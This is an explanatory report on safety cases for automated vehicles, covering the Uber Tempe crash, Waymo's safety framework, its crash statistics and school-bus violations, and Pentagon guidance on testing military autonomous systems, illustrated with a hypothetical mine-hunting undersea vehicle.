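On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The car determined 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such situations, partly to avoid braking for false alarms and partly to let the human operator take over. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

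Uber had no formal safety plan, but its design relied on two claims: that an attentive operator could prevent a crash, and that the operator would be attentive. The first claim was probably true, since the NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The second was false, because the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before the impact.

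The operator was distracted even though she had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. A safer test car would have failed less often and so made this complacency worse. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in its cars, who could have noticed both the pedestrian and the phone.

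Evidence against the second claim was available before the crash. Each car had a camera facing the operator, and Uber had used the recordings to identify 18 operators who broke its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. But supervisors rarely checked the videos unless someone reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also allowed the car to brake hard without waiting for the operator.

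## Waymo's driverless taxis and evidence from operation

Unlike the Uber car in Tempe, which depended on its operator to prevent a crash, Waymo's taxis carry no operator, so the company has to show that they are safe enough without one. Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Other American driverless-car companies don't publish how far their cars drive without a human driver, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Waymo does, and its total was 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026.

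### How Waymo builds its case

*Building a Credible Case for Safety*, by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo (2023), describes the company's approach. The top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", the usual definition of safety in car standards. The claim covers the whole taxi service, including dispatching, roadside help and the remote assistants who respond to requests from the cars but do not steer them.

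Waymo sorts hazards by their origin. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between two sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, for instance if it drives too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from everything around the driving, such as a stranger getting into the car.

For behavioural hazards, Favarò and colleagues also record what each test covers: how severe the possible harm is, whether the car starts a conflict or responds to one, which ability the test measures, whether all systems are working, and whether the result is a single event or an average. One set of tests, for example, compares the car with a computer model of a sober driver who is watching the road. These tests cover only conflicts other road users start, so they give no evidence about conflicts the car starts.

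Waymo's safety case is a set of tables in ordinary language, without diagrams. Every acceptance criterion needs two supporting claims: that the criterion is reasonable, and that credible evidence shows the car meets it. Waymo added columns for limitations and counter-arguments in response to Leveson's criticism that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. In the published template, the last column records why Waymo rejected alternatives, which is narrower than the full counter-case that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

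*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains how Waymo's safety case relates to individual software releases. Waymo approves each release using its Safety Framework, a fixed set of methods and rules. In the safety case, Waymo argues that applying this framework consistently keeps the risk acceptable in every release. Waymo therefore doesn't need a new case for every update, but a gap in the framework can affect successive releases.

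The framework has twelve criteria. The grouping below is simplified, since several criteria use more than one source of evidence.

| Main evidence | Criteria | What Waymo has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and engineering checks | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Engineers have looked for causes of harm, reduced the serious ones and tested each requirement |
| Scenarios in simulation and on closed courses | Collision avoidance; part of traffic-rule compliance | The car handles conflicts at least as well as the model driver and follows the rules in prepared scenes |
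| Road driving, with and without a test driver, extended by simulation | Predicted collision risk; impeded progress; vulnerable road users; high-severity risks; the rest of traffic-rule compliance | Predicted rates of crashes, obstructions and violations meet their targets |
| Records of faults and open risks | Conservative severity estimates; risk management | Engineers have assessed every fault at its worst plausible severity and dealt with open risks on time |
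| Driverless service | Field safety | Staff notice new dangers and can restrict or suspend the service |

The predicted crash rate depends heavily on simulation. It combines real collisions with "counterfactual" ones, in which software replays a recorded event and calculates what would have happened if, for instance, a test driver had not taken over. The prediction can only be as accurate as the software's model of how other road users would have reacted. The most convincing check is to record the predicted rate before a release and compare it with the rate in service. Favarò and colleagues describe such a comparison as part of Waymo's monitoring, but neither paper reports the predictions or their errors.

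### Who approves a release

Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the candidate release. A steering committee of senior staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to relax a target after seeing a bad result.

No criterion has formal priority over the others. The board weighs the results qualitatively, because Favarò and colleagues think such different risks cannot yet be combined into one number. Even so, they note that single events have blocked releases or restricted the service.

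The board also decides in which conditions the cars may use the new software, how quickly it spreads through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive and how those miles are divided among the cities. A mileage cap limits the harm from an undiscovered fault. If a fault causes one serious crash every 2 million miles on average, a cap of 500,000 miles gives a 78% chance that no such crash happens before the board reviews the release again. But the first stage will then probably end without revealing the fault.

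### What each step could show

A new service produces evidence about minor crashes long before it produces evidence about serious ones. The table applies the rule that showing a rate below one event in N miles takes about 3N miles without an event. The human crash rates are averages from Waymo for the areas where it operates.

| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Miles without an event needed to show a lower rate |
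|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.91 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.68 | 1.8 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.23 | 13 million |

Waymo first drove with trained operators on board. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million such miles, which it describes as enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of the mildest collisions. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues report in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* that Waymo had driven only 7.1 million driverless miles by the end of October 2023, when it was already operating in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Even with a perfect record, that would have been too few miles to show that its cars caused fewer serious injuries than human drivers. Waymo must have based its expansion on milder crashes, simulation and engineering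 judgement, and the evidence about serious injuries came later.

Each new city raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In Atlanta, the cars had driven 5.4 million miles by March 2026 without a serious-injury crash, and Waymo (2026) calculates that human drivers would have had about 1.2. A driver with the human rate would have a 30% chance of having no such crash over that distance. For serious injuries, Waymo therefore has to argue that results from other cities apply to Atlanta. Waymo's injury rates give this some support, since they vary only from 0.57 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.93 in Atlanta.

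### The crash comparison

Kusano and colleagues published a larger comparison in 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The data on Waymo's crashes came from reports that operators must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. The human benchmark came from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates in the same areas. Kusano and colleagues excluded freeways and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They counted every crash, regardless of who caused it.

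Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployment and with suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars. Waymo (2025) estimated an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes but warned that this figure is based on few events.

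The update to 220.6 million miles uses the same method. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | 82% | 77–86% |
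| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |

The reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares crash types across several operators' cars, puts the reduction in the 7.1-million-mile study at 80%.

Waymo's employees did these calculations, but they used public crash reports and published the list, so others can repeat the work. IIHS did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. This is good independent support for the size of the injury reduction.

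### How far the benchmark can be trusted

The federal government estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 73% instead of 82%, so the conclusion that Waymo's cars have fewer of them does not depend on it. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes involving airbag deployment or serious injury, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse by comparison.

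The count of three serious crashes is less certain. Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 94% to 88%.

The mix of roads has a larger effect. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, because the benchmark there is 7.25 per million miles, against 2.03 in Phoenix. If the San Francisco benchmark were too high, the overall result would be too favourable. Without San Francisco, the reduction in injury crashes is about 71%. IIHS found a much smaller advantage in San Francisco, with 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, though that figure includes crashes without injuries and covers an earlier period.

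Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because it lacks data on when people drive in each district. None of its cities has much snow, so the data provide little evidence about how safely the cars would drive in their first winter in a northern city. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

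The benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars. That makes it the right comparison for estimating what would happen if the taxis replaced current traffic, but beating it doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

Finally, the 220.6 million miles cover many software versions. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a version that the whole fleet used for a month would cover about 17 million. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 68 injury crashes and four serious-injury crashes. Waymo can therefore estimate each version's injury rate fairly well within a month. But even a month with no serious injuries would barely show that the version has a lower serious-injury rate than human drivers.

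### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo's data do not list deaths separately from serious injuries. At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be about 2.4 deaths in Waymo's 220.6 million miles. Even if there were none, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate at 95% confidence would be 1.36 per 100 million miles, still above the average.

Counting every crash regardless of fault, as Waymo's own comparison does, adds a death to the record. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the other vehicles died. With one death in the mileage up to March 2026, the upper limit on the death rate rises to about 2.15 per 100 million miles. That rules out a rate more than about twice the national average, but not one slightly above it.

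Kalra and Paddock's simplest test requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo will have passed that distance in the summer of 2026, but after one death the test requires 435 million miles, which the fleet would reach in spring 2027 at its present pace. Comparison with the national average would still be rough because that average includes freeways and country roads. Waymo itself advises against using it.

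The better evidence on deaths is indirect. Serious-injury crashes have fallen by at least 82%, and most deaths come from the same kinds of crash. The cars therefore probably cause fewer deaths too, unless they have a rare fault that leads straight to a fatal crash.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing in front of it. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around such a bus. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one, the car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing the street.

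*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had designed the software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that had stopped correctly could start again if the software calculated that it was in the bus's way, so a feature meant to keep traffic moving overrode a rule that protects children. Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars by 17 November 2025 and announced a formal recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. It said the cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus and that no collisions had occurred. But a child who steps out from behind the bus may be hidden from the sensors until it is too late to stop.

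Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the total number of violations in Austin had risen to 23 by late January and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. Both districts asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school.

One of the later violations had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent its remote assistants the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus. The car's software had acted cautiously, so correcting the driving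 software alone could not have prevented this violation.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. The correction may still have reduced the rate of violations, since the fleet kept growing and the later period may have been longer. To find out, NHTSA needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the police do not issue a citation for every violation.

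A separate investigation concerns a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. She ran into the road from behind a stopped vehicle and had minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, whereas an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The figure for the human driver comes from a model and depends on its assumptions. If the modelled driver also approaches at 17 miles per hour, the comparison does not show whether a careful driver would have slowed down earlier outside a school. NHTSA is examining this question as part of how the cars are meant to behave in school zones.

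### Why the average did not reveal the fault

None of the reported school-bus violations caused a crash, so they do not appear in the crash statistics. Waymo's cars had six crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 82 expected at the human rate, a reduction of 93%. If one violation had injured a child, the reduction would still have been 91%.

On average, Waymo's cars probably still cause far fewer injuries in these cities than human drivers would over the same distance. But the safety case also includes a claim about traffic rules, and the claim that the cars wait for school buses was false. Good performance at intersections cannot make up for this, because the school bus claim concerns a specific danger to specific people. Favarò and colleagues make the same point more generally when they ask for evidence about single events as well as averages.

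UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, addresses this problem with safety performance indicators. Each indicator links a measurement to one claim in the safety case and sets a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt and the overall crash rate is excellent. Crash counts are lagging indicators because they change only after harm has occurred, while an illegal pass is a leading indicator that can give a warning before anyone is injured.

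For school buses, the claims and indicators might look like this. The thresholds are invented.

```
C1  The car stays stopped until the bus switches off its signals
    Indicator  Illegal passes: fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters
    Sources    Car recordings, bus cameras, police, schools

    C2  The car recognises a bus with active signals
        Indicator  Missed signals in a reviewed sample of recordings

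    C3  The software never treats "I am in the way" as a reason to go
        Indicator  Any start while the signals are active

    C4  Remote assistants identify active signals correctly
        Indicator  Wrong answers to test questions hidden in daily work
```

The fault in the recalled software would have violated C3, and the assistant's wrong answer violated C4. An indicator for C1 alone would have shown that something was wrong, but not which part to repair.

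Testing such indicators takes far less driving than testing a claim about deaths. Showing at 95% confidence that the cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 school buses with active signals takes about 30,000 encounters without a violation. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that the fleet encounters school buses thousands of times every week. If 3,000 encounters a week involved active signals, the test would take ten weeks.

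When a violation occurs, the developer should treat it as a defeater and withdraw the claim until there is new evidence. The developer also has to shrink the operational design domain, for instance by keeping cars off the affected streets at school times, as the two districts requested. Engineers then look for other claims that depend on the same feature. Waymo's explanation also mentions public buses, so a correction tested only with school buses might leave a similar fault elsewhere. After the repair, the indicator has to show that the violations have stopped, because installing the correction on every car doesn't show that it works.

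Waymo's framework already contains most of what this requires. The criterion on traffic rules can include success rates per encounter, and the one on field safety allows a partial suspension of the service. But Favarò and colleagues publish no targets, so an outsider cannot tell whether Waymo had no target for school buses, had set one too low, or knew that the cars were missing it and kept operating them.

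### Outside checks and legal requirements

The main objection to Waymo's safety case is that the public cannot read it. Favarò and colleagues call their 2023 publication "a methods paper, not a results paper", and the 2025 paper leaves out the numbers. In the review they describe, safety experts who did not develop the methods write the case, the owners of the methods check it, and a further reviewer looks for bias. This separation is sensible, and the Nimrod's safety case would have benefited from it. But all the reviewers work for the company that wants to expand the service, and neither paper reports an outside audit of the complete case. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published the structure of its safety case, so readers can at least see which claims it makes.

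Publishing the full case could help competitors and attackers by revealing known weaknesses. A regulator or independent assessor could instead read the case in confidence. The company could also publish its claims, targets and indicator results without the underlying engineering data.

American federal law does not require a safety case. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet existing standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. In 2021, Waymo proposed that developers should certify a detailed safety case as the first step towards federal rules. IIHS considers the current reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies do not have to report their mileage.

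Other authorities have gone further or plan to:

- **California** issues its own permits for driverless cars. In April 2025, its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed revised rules that would require companies to submit a safety case.
- **The European Union** has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since August 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The manufacturer has to document its safety concept and show the approval authority that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The authority also audits the company's safety management.
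- **The United Nations** forum for vehicle regulations has drafted a regulation on automated driving systems that combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer, tests and monitoring in service. The forum set June 2026 as its target for adoption.
- **Britain** passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. Its safety principles must aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, and the detailed evidence requirements depend on further regulations.

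The British standard would require a different comparison from the one Waymo publishes, because Waymo's benchmark is the average human driver, who is not always careful or competent. That comparison would be hard to make, since nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover. Waymo's model of an attentive driver could partly make up for the missing data, but the regulator would need evidence that the model's braking, and its speed near a school, match those of a careful person.

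## A military autonomous vehicle on the way to fielding

Waymo could gather much of its evidence on the streets where its taxis now work. Developers of a military vehicle can rarely gather evidence in the conditions that matter most, which are those of a war that may never happen, against an opponent who hides its methods. They have to build their case from simulations, test ranges and exercises, and after each step somebody must decide whether the vehicle is ready for the next.

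The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice to the American government teams that test military autonomous vehicles. It is a companion to the department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems. One of its examples is an unnamed autonomous undersea vehicle with no stated task. Suppose a navy wants this vehicle to search the seabed near a harbour for mines and bring back a map. This task and all the vehicle's test figures below are invented for illustration.

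### How the vehicle makes decisions

The department describes the vehicle's behaviour as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The vehicle observes when its sonar turns echoes into digital signals. It orients itself when its software compares the signals with a stored model of the world and labels an echo as a rock or a mine. It then decides whether to take a closer look, continue the search or return to base, depending partly on the battery charge. It acts by moving its fins and propeller, which changes what the sonar picks up next.

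An error can grow as it passes through the loop. If the sonar's direction is off by a few degrees, the software will place a rock slightly to one side of its real position, and the vehicle will steer around the empty spot and hit the rock. This can happen even if every component passed its own test. Components can also disturb each other, as in the department's example of an acoustic communications array that interferes with a sonar.

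The vehicle orients and decides entirely in software, so testers can study those steps quickly in a simulated sea. Observing and acting depend on real water, so testers will overestimate what the vehicle can do if the simulation gives it perfect sonar data.

The requirements can also be vague or contradictory. The department describes engineers who want a robot arm to grasp a tool but touch no objects. Similarly, the mine-hunter must keep its distance from objects but get close enough to a mine to identify it. A list of every object to avoid will never be complete, and nobody can test an instruction to behave sensibly. The claims in an assurance case come from these requirements, so they will have the same faults.

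### What an assurance case offers and costs

Assurance cases are one of 29 methods in the guidebook. The main benefit the Department of Defense expects from them is justified confidence that the system will work as intended. It also expects them to reveal problems early, improve the design, help with certification and show which evidence supports which requirement. The guidebook matches its methods to 15 difficulties in testing autonomous systems and lists assurance cases as helping with all of them except poor requirements and missing test facilities.

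An assurance case takes time and staff. A case for a complicated system is itself complicated and hard to maintain, and it is hard to judge how much confidence the whole case justifies. The guidebook gives no figures for the effort or the benefits, so a programme manager can't use it to work out whether a case will be worthwhile.

The department recommends developing the case together with the system, so that each can lead to changes in the other. It also wants testers involved when the requirements are written. For the mine-hunter, an early claim might be "The vehicle reports at least 90% of the mines it passes." Anyone working out how to support this claim will soon find that testers need a recording of the raw sonar data and of the label the software gave each echo, so they can tell why the vehicle missed a mine. Including a recorder in the hull's design is easier and less expensive than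 adding one after the hull is built.

The department suggests structuring the case as claims, arguments and evidence, and recommends AMLAS for components that use machine learning. Its example diagram comes from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*. The guidebook contains no complete case for the undersea vehicle, but the department plans to add case studies from sea, land, air and space.

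### A separate case for each decision

Tate points out that permission to test a system on a range and permission to field it require different arguments and different evidence. Applied to the mine-hunter, the sequence of decisions might look like this:

| | Release for range tests | Release for trials with the fleet | Fielding for harbour searches | Software update after fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
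| **Claim** | The vehicle stays inside the range and harms nobody | Crews can run it safely near other ships | It finds enough mines, and crews use its map correctly | The new version is no worse, and its safety functions still work |
| **Simulation** | Failed sensors, strong currents, lost contact | Crews at simulated consoles | Seabeds and weather that no live trial covered | All earlier scenarios, plus new ones for the change |
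| **Live trials** | Tank tests; the software on an older vehicle | Range runs against dummy mines | A realistic exercise with ordinary crews | A few runs aimed at whatever changed |
| **Adversarial tests** | False commands to the emergency stop | Jammed signals and false positions | Decoys, disguised mines, tampered data | Earlier attacks again, plus newly discovered ones |
| **Runtime records** | Emergency stops in the tank | Every emergency stop on the range | Emergency stops and crew corrections in the exercise | Records from real missions |
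| **Trials with operators** | The test team practises recovering the vehicle | Crews practise taking over control | Crews check maps that contain planted errors | Crews report behaviour that surprises them |

The case for **range tests** can rely mostly on a runtime monitor. If the vehicle goes too deep or approaches the edge of the range, the monitor stops the motor and drops a weight so that the vehicle floats to the surface. The case does not have to show that the vehicle can find a mine. According to the department, a validated monitor of this kind means that weaker evidence is enough for the rest of the system. But the developers then have to test the monitor as well and work out exactly where to set its safety limits.

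To claim at 95% confidence that the emergency stop fails less than once in 100 uses, the team needs about 300 stops without a failure. It could do 280 of them with the vehicle's real computer connected to a simulated sea, and 20 in the water. The simulated stops would also test whether the computer reacts in time. The 20 stops in the water would by themselves support only a claim that the failure rate is below 14%, so the case needs a further claim that the simulation reproduces currents and buoyancy well enough.

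The range team also needs a hazard analysis, because a monitor can only react to dangers that somebody thought of. The department recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which engineers ask how each command could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short. It cites a 2023 study by Bowers and Thomas, in which a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety checks but before the flight tests. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. For example, some procedures for passing control between the person and the AI were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might not have been safe.

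Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, co-wrote the handbook on STPA. STPA nonetheless fits well with assurance cases, since each issue it uncovers can enter the case as a defeater. However, its results depend heavily on the analysts' skill, and it does not produce probabilities.

For **trials with the fleet**, the evidence that the emergency stop works is still useful, but the claim that stopping is safe needs a new argument. A vehicle that floats to the surface is out of danger on an empty range, but near other ships it may come up in front of one, and in wartime the enemy may collect it. A monitor that triggers the stop too often can also ruin the case for fielding, because a vehicle that surfaces every ten minutes would find very few mines.

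The fleet trials also have to cover handovers of control. Radio hardly works underwater, so the vehicle searches without supervision and a crew member takes over when it surfaces. The department wants testers to examine such transitions, including what happens if the person who should intervene does not.

The case for fielding has several audiences. Tate distinguishes the commander, who needs enough justified confidence to authorise the vehicle's use, from the operator, who needs to know when to rely on it. Test results can support the commander's confidence, but the operator's judgement also depends on training and display design. Because of automation bias, crews may accept a wrong map, so testers should include some map errors in the trial and count how many the crews notice.

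The department suggests certifying an autonomous system for one task at a time, much as a trainee qualifies for one job after another. The navy might first approve the mine-hunter for sandy harbours in peacetime, then for rocky seabeds or hostile waters once it has evidence about them. This gets a useful vehicle into service sooner, but it relies on commanders respecting the limits. American aircrews, for example, began using the GBU-12 bomb against moving vehicles, although it was designed for buildings and other fixed targets. A commander under pressure might similarly send the mine-hunter to a rocky coast, where the assurance case would not support relying on the vehicle's map.

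After an update, developers have to decide which tests to repeat. If they have separated safety-critical code from the rest, and the assurance case includes evidence that the separation works, a new map display should not require another 300 emergency stops. A vehicle that continues to learn during missions is harder to assess, because it may have changed since it was tested. The department warns that such a system can forget its training for rare situations if it mostly encounters common ones. For example, a mine-hunter that spent a year in mine-free harbours could become worse at recognising mines.

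### Carrying results from one stage to the next

No single method is both broad and realistic, so the Department of Defense recommends alternating between many cheap tests and a few expensive ones. Simulations can run much faster than real time, and the department mentions trillions of scenarios. Running that many is only possible if the simulation is very simple. At one second of computing per scenario, 10,000 processors would need more than three years to run one trillion.

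The cheap tests show where the software succeeds easily, where it fails and where the results are uncertain. Testers then concentrate live trials on the uncertain conditions, since a trial with a predictable outcome adds little information. They begin with single components, such as the sonar and its classification software, and work up to the complete vehicle.

The live trials also test the simulation. Suppose the simulation predicts that the vehicle will find 95% of mines on a sandy seabed, but on the range the vehicle finds only 31 of 40 dummy mines, not the expected 38. If the prediction were correct, a result this bad would occur about once in 8,000 such trials, so the simulation is almost certainly wrong. The engineers might discover that the vehicle's acoustic modem disturbs its sonar, which the simulation had left out. They would then add the disturbance, repeat the simulated runs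 and go back to the range.

In the assurance case, this result is a defeater for every claim that relied on the faulty simulation. Some of those claims may have supported earlier decisions. If the emergency stop also uses the sonar, for example, the team should reconsider the release for range tests before it puts the vehicle back in the water.

Agreement between the simulation and the live trials is fairly weak evidence. The live result of 38 out of 40 matches the simulation's prediction, but it is also compatible with any detection rate from about 83% to 99%. It provides no evidence about detection on muddy or rocky seabeds.

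Concentrating live trials on uncertain conditions can hide errors. If the simulation wrongly shows that mud is easy, nobody will test the real vehicle in mud, and engineers cannot infer a neural network's performance there from its results on sand and rock. The team could reduce this risk by reserving some live runs for randomly chosen conditions. The team also can't use results from deliberately difficult trials to estimate how many mines the vehicle will find on ordinary missions.

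Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real and simulated elements in one event. Live elements are real equipment in a real environment, virtual elements are simulated equipment or surroundings, often with real people at the controls, and constructive elements exist only as computer models. For example, the real mine-hunter might run in real water while a computer adds 30 artificial mines and a hostile patrol boat, and a crew follows the mission from a simulated control room. Testers usually start with mostly constructive elements and replace them with real ones as the vehicle matures.

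This kind of test is cheaper and safer than laying live mines, and the team can repeat it exactly. But the artificial echoes bypass the sonar and go straight into the software, so they test how the vehicle orients itself and decides, not how well it observes. In the assurance case, the 30 artificial mines should count as evidence about the software only.

Developers can also install the software on an older vehicle whose behaviour they know well. In aviation, such stand-ins range from foam model aircraft to the X-62A VISTA, a modified fighter jet. Evidence about the software's choices may carry over to the new vehicle if the two have similar sensors and move in similar ways, but evidence about turning circles and stopping distances does not.

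Since some rare failures will appear only after fielding, the department recommends continued monitoring, regular tests in realistic conditions, and "red teams" that try to make the fielded system fail. Divers could check a random sample of the areas the mine-hunter has marked as free of mines, since the navy would otherwise learn about missed mines only when a ship hit one.

### What the Pentagon's rules require

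DoD Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The mine-hunter is unarmed, so the directive does not cover it, but it would cover a version that chose and attacked ships by itself. DoD still recommends applying the directive's testing principles to all autonomous systems.

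Senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Few test results will exist at the first review, so the assurance case has to concentrate then on the design and on how the developers plan to test it.

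The directive requires realistic tests of the hardware and software, an analysis of unexpected behaviour, and tests against cyberattacks. For systems with AI, testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. After a software change, further tests must show that critical safety features still work. If the change adds a new operating state, such as a mode for shallow water, testers may have to examine how the weapon behaves in it.

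The directive sets no numerical limits for performance. The department sees this as an advantage and cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. It also believes this approach has helped the directive last, since the 2023 revision made only minor changes to the 2012 original. The disadvantage is that developers don't know in advance how much evidence will be enough, and officials who want a weapon could accept less. A programme can avoid much of this problem by agreeing on limits for its own system before testing, as Waymo's Safety Board does for each release.

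The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, covers operational and live fire testing of armed and unarmed systems with AI. Operational testing examines whether a system works for its users under realistic conditions. Live fire testing examines how well it survives attack and, for weapons, how lethal it is.

Its most specific rules concern data. Developers train the model on one data set, adjust it with a second and share a third with the testers. A fourth, the independent test set, stays secret from the developers and shares no examples with the other three. It must reflect real operations but also include unfamiliar examples, and it should grow over time. For the mine-hunter, it might contain sonar images of a mine type that the network has never encountered. These rules are stricter than SMIRK's verification, which reused the training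 scenarios. Developers can still gradually work out what the secret set contains if they receive detailed results after every attempt.

Testers also have to study whether users can predict what the system will do, notice unexpected behaviour, and react in time. Live fire tests have to include attacks on the AI itself. An opponent might tamper with the training data, shape a mine so that the network classifies it as a rock, or capture a vehicle and extract information from its software.

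The programme needs a plan for monitoring the system after fielding and criteria for when to test it again. Testers must support ways of switching the system off or returning to an earlier version if problems appear. The manual does not require an assurance case, but following it would produce much of the evidence for one.

The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, though the department intends to add them when the testing methods are more mature. If the mine-hunter had learned to steer by trial and error, testers would lack specific rules for one of its hardest parts to assess.

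### Who accepts the remaining risk

Separate offices at the Pentagon check performance, safety, cybersecurity and compliance with the law. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that this division can hide dangers. A cybersecurity team may look for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. But both may fail to check whether an opponent could feed the sensors a signal that makes the vehicle steer into a ship. Most of the researchers work at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, but their framework is a proposal and doesn't replace any existing procedure.

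It collects all the evidence under one top claim: as long as the system stays inside its stated limits of use, it does its job "without introducing unacceptable risks", from the first design until its retirement. The work has three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The developers describe the need, the system and its users, define the claims, and write an assurance plan that states who will do what and how the case will be judged.
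2. **Establish.** They test the system, correct its faults and test it again until the responsible people accept the case.
3. **Maintain.** They monitor the system in use, control changes, investigate incidents and return to an earlier phase when necessary.

The word "unacceptable" implies that some risk will remain. Kapusta and colleagues define risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability. They consider a system assured only when the relevant people have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case behind it. For the mine-hunter, somebody has to agree, for example, that missing up to 10% of mines in a sandy harbour is tolerable given the alternatives.

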